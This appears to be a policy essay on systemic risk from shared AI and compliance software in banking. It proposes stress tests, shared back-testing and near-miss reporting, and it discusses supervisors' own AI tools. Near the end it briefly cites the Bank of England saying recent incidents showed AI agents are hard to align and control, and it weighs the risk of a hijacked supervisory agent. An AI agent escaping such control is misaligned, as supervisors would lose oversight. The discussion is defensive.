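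The Bank of England has not committed to a market-wide AI test. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported in October that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. These exercises examine how banks, investors and others affect one another, whereas ordinary stress tests assess institutions separately. The current exercise, on private markets, ends in 2027.

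The planned tests begin with an incident that firms can see. A shared monitoring fault might go unnoticed for years, so the hardest part of testing for one would come before anybody declared an incident. The emphasis on cyber attacks is still understandable, because 88% of firms responding to the Bank and FCA's research expected the cyber capabilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, also warned that AI was deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

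### A stress test for a shared monitoring fault

A test of this kind could run in five stages:

1. The authority and a supplier secretly choose a fault, such as an update that drops one type of payment. They install it in test copies of the monitoring systems at twenty banks.
2. The banks run their normal checks on the test copies, and the authority records which banks find the fault and how long they take.
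3. A bank that finds the fault decides whom to tell. The authority measures how long the warning takes to reach the other nineteen.
4. Each bank estimates how many past cases it would have to re-examine and how many investigators it would need.
5. Correspondent banks and large depositors say what they would do on hearing the news. The authority gives their answers to the twenty banks, which then revise their plans.

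The fourth stage could reveal a problem that no single bank would notice. Suppose each of the twenty banks has to review 200,000 old alerts at 20 minutes each, or about 67,000 hours of work per bank. A bank that plans to hire 100 temporary investigators, each working 1,600 hours a year, expects to finish in five months. But together the banks plan to hire 2,000 investigators. If only 300 are available, the reviews will take two years and nine months.

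The test should also cover what banks do with the faulty software while they wait for a repair. The Bank of England convenes a group of AI experts and firms, and its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that a kill switch could block payments across the financial system. If twenty banks switched off faulty sanctions screening and held their payments on the same day, the disruption could do more immediate harm than the fault. The authority might need to decide in advance which payments banks could release.

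Banks would object to the cost, since few have a complete test copy of their monitoring systems and staff would have to stop reviewing real alerts to take part. Staff would know they were being tested and check more carefully than usual, so the results would overstate their normal performance. The answers in the fifth stage would be guesses, because a correspondent bank can't be sure how it would behave in a panic. An authority could start with a cheaper discussion exercise covering only the last three stages, but it would learn nothing about how well banks detect faults.

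### How firms check a shared margin model

Derivatives firms already share a regulatory calculation and report its failures. Regulators require many firms that trade derivatives without a clearing house to exchange initial margin, which is collateral that covers losses if one side defaults. The margin must cover 99% of likely losses over ten days. If each firm used its own model, the two sides of a trade would constantly disagree about the amount. To prevent this, the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), introduced the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM) in 2016.

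Each firm calculates how much its trades would gain or lose if interest rates, share prices or other market factors moved. SIMM supplies the size of the moves and the correlations between them. For two risks that would require margins of a and b on their own, with a correlation of ρ, the combined margin is essentially

margin = √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

If a is $3 million, b is $4 million and the correlation is 0.5, the margin is about $6.1 million. If ISDA had wrongly set the correlation at 0.2, the margin would be about $5.5 million, or 10% too low. Every pair of firms with similar trades would hold too little collateral, and they would all need it most at the same time.

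Firms look for such errors by back-testing, which compares the margin SIMM requires for a portfolio with what the portfolio would have lost over ten days. Losses should exceed the margin about 1% of the time. If they exceed it much more often, the model is probably setting the margin too low, and the firm and its counterparty can agree on extra collateral. Firms also report significant shortfalls to ISDA, which can see whether several firms have the same problem. Shortfalls on the same kind of trade at ten firms suggest a fault in the model, whereas a shortfall at one firm may come from an unusual portfolio.

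ISDA recalibrates the model using data from recent years and from a period of market stress. It did this once a year until 2025, when it moved to twice a year. More frequent updates keep the model closer to current markets, but all its users have to install and test each one.

A revision of EU derivatives law that took effect in December 2024 made the European Banking Authority (EBA) responsible for validating the parts of the model that all firms share, including its design, its calibration and the range of trades it covers. National authorities still decide whether each firm may use the model and whether it does so properly. This saves national authorities from repeating the same work, and none has reason to assume that another has done it. But firms that use the model have to pay fees for the EBA's work, and national authorities may be less likely to look for a fault that the EBA has overlooked.

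A similar arrangement for compliance software would need a substitute for back-testing, because a bank may never learn that a customer was laundering money, whereas market prices show within ten days whether the margin was enough. Planted cases could partly serve this purpose. Banks that use the same product could run a common set of them every quarter and report the misses to an independent body, which would look for patterns and ask the supplier for fixes.

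Secrecy is a harder problem. ISDA publishes its method, so anyone can look for mistakes. If a compliance supplier published its rules, launderers could read them too. Suppliers also compete and would not want a central body to examine their models. An authority would probably have to make participation compulsory and check the models confidentially, so fewer outsiders could notice what it missed.

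### Sharing near misses

Authorities could also require banks to share near misses, which are faults that somebody caught before they did serious harm. In the twenty-bank example, where each bank has a 5% chance of finding a shared fault, sharing warnings cuts the average number of banks left with the fault from 19 to about seven, without any bank hiring another reviewer.

US aviation has had such a system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes safety warnings. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA can't punish anyone, which makes people more willing to report.

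Financial authorities already have some of the tools they would need for this monitoring. In April 2025, the FSB published a common format for reporting operational and cyber incidents, known as FIRE, and it suggests using the format for incidents involving AI. In July 2026, the Bank of England launched a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which brings regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre together with financial institutions that have access to advanced AI models, Business Quarter reported. The forum deals with cyber threats and defences. Extending it to compliance faults would take little effort, but the warnings would also need to reach smaller banks that buy all their software.

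Penalties and confidentiality clauses can discourage banks from reporting faults, and banks may also fear embarrassment if a report leaks. Protection from penalties would encourage reporting, but it could also excuse negligence. A bank that reports a fault within days of finding it deserves different treatment from TD Bank, whose staff had known about the ACH gap for years. Regulators could limit the protection to prompt reports and require the bank to repair the fault and review past cases.

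Warnings can also help criminals. If the authority notified hundreds of banks that a product ignores certain cheques, a launderer with a contact at any of them could learn which cheques to use. The authority could first give the supplier a few days to prepare a fix, as security researchers often do with software flaws, and then send banks the warning and the fix together. If the fix would take months, banks would need the warning sooner so that they could review those cheques another way.

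### Supervisors' own AI

Danielsson and Uthemann advise authorities to use different AI engines from the firms they supervise, which would provide another check on shared mistakes. This advice becomes harder to follow as banks adopt more models. If the banks in a country already use models from every leading developer, the authority has no major supplier left to choose. It could instead use a different method, as the Dutch central bank did with bunq's customers.

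An authority can also use data that no single bank has. If a launderer sends money through five banks, each bank sees only one step, which may look ordinary. An authority with records from all five could follow the money. But a central database of every customer's payments would seriously intrude on privacy and attract hackers. The authority could reduce these risks by asking for full records only in selected cases, though it would then have to know which cases to choose.

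So far, supervisors seem to use language models mainly as assistants. According to Breeden, the Prudential Regulation Authority is exploring using them to extract data from documents and to let staff question its data in ordinary language. An AI agent could also compare every bank's notices of software changes with its reports, and ask for an explanation when a type of report suddenly became rare. Supervisors have too few staff to do this for every bank. The FSB encourages them to explore AI tools for monitoring.

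A supervisor's agent could also create risks. It would need access to confidential information from many banks, so a hacker who took control of it could learn about all their weaknesses. In November, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents. Supervisors could also trust the agent too much and stop looking at banks it rated as sound. And if it asked too many pointless questions, banks would have to pay for staff or more agents to answer them.

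These dangers are smaller if the agent can only read data and draft questions, and a supervisor decides what to send. Some checks don't need an agent. A simple program could compare suspicious activity reports with threshold reports every night for every bank in the country, to look for the kind of mismatch that exposed Commonwealth Bank's missing code.
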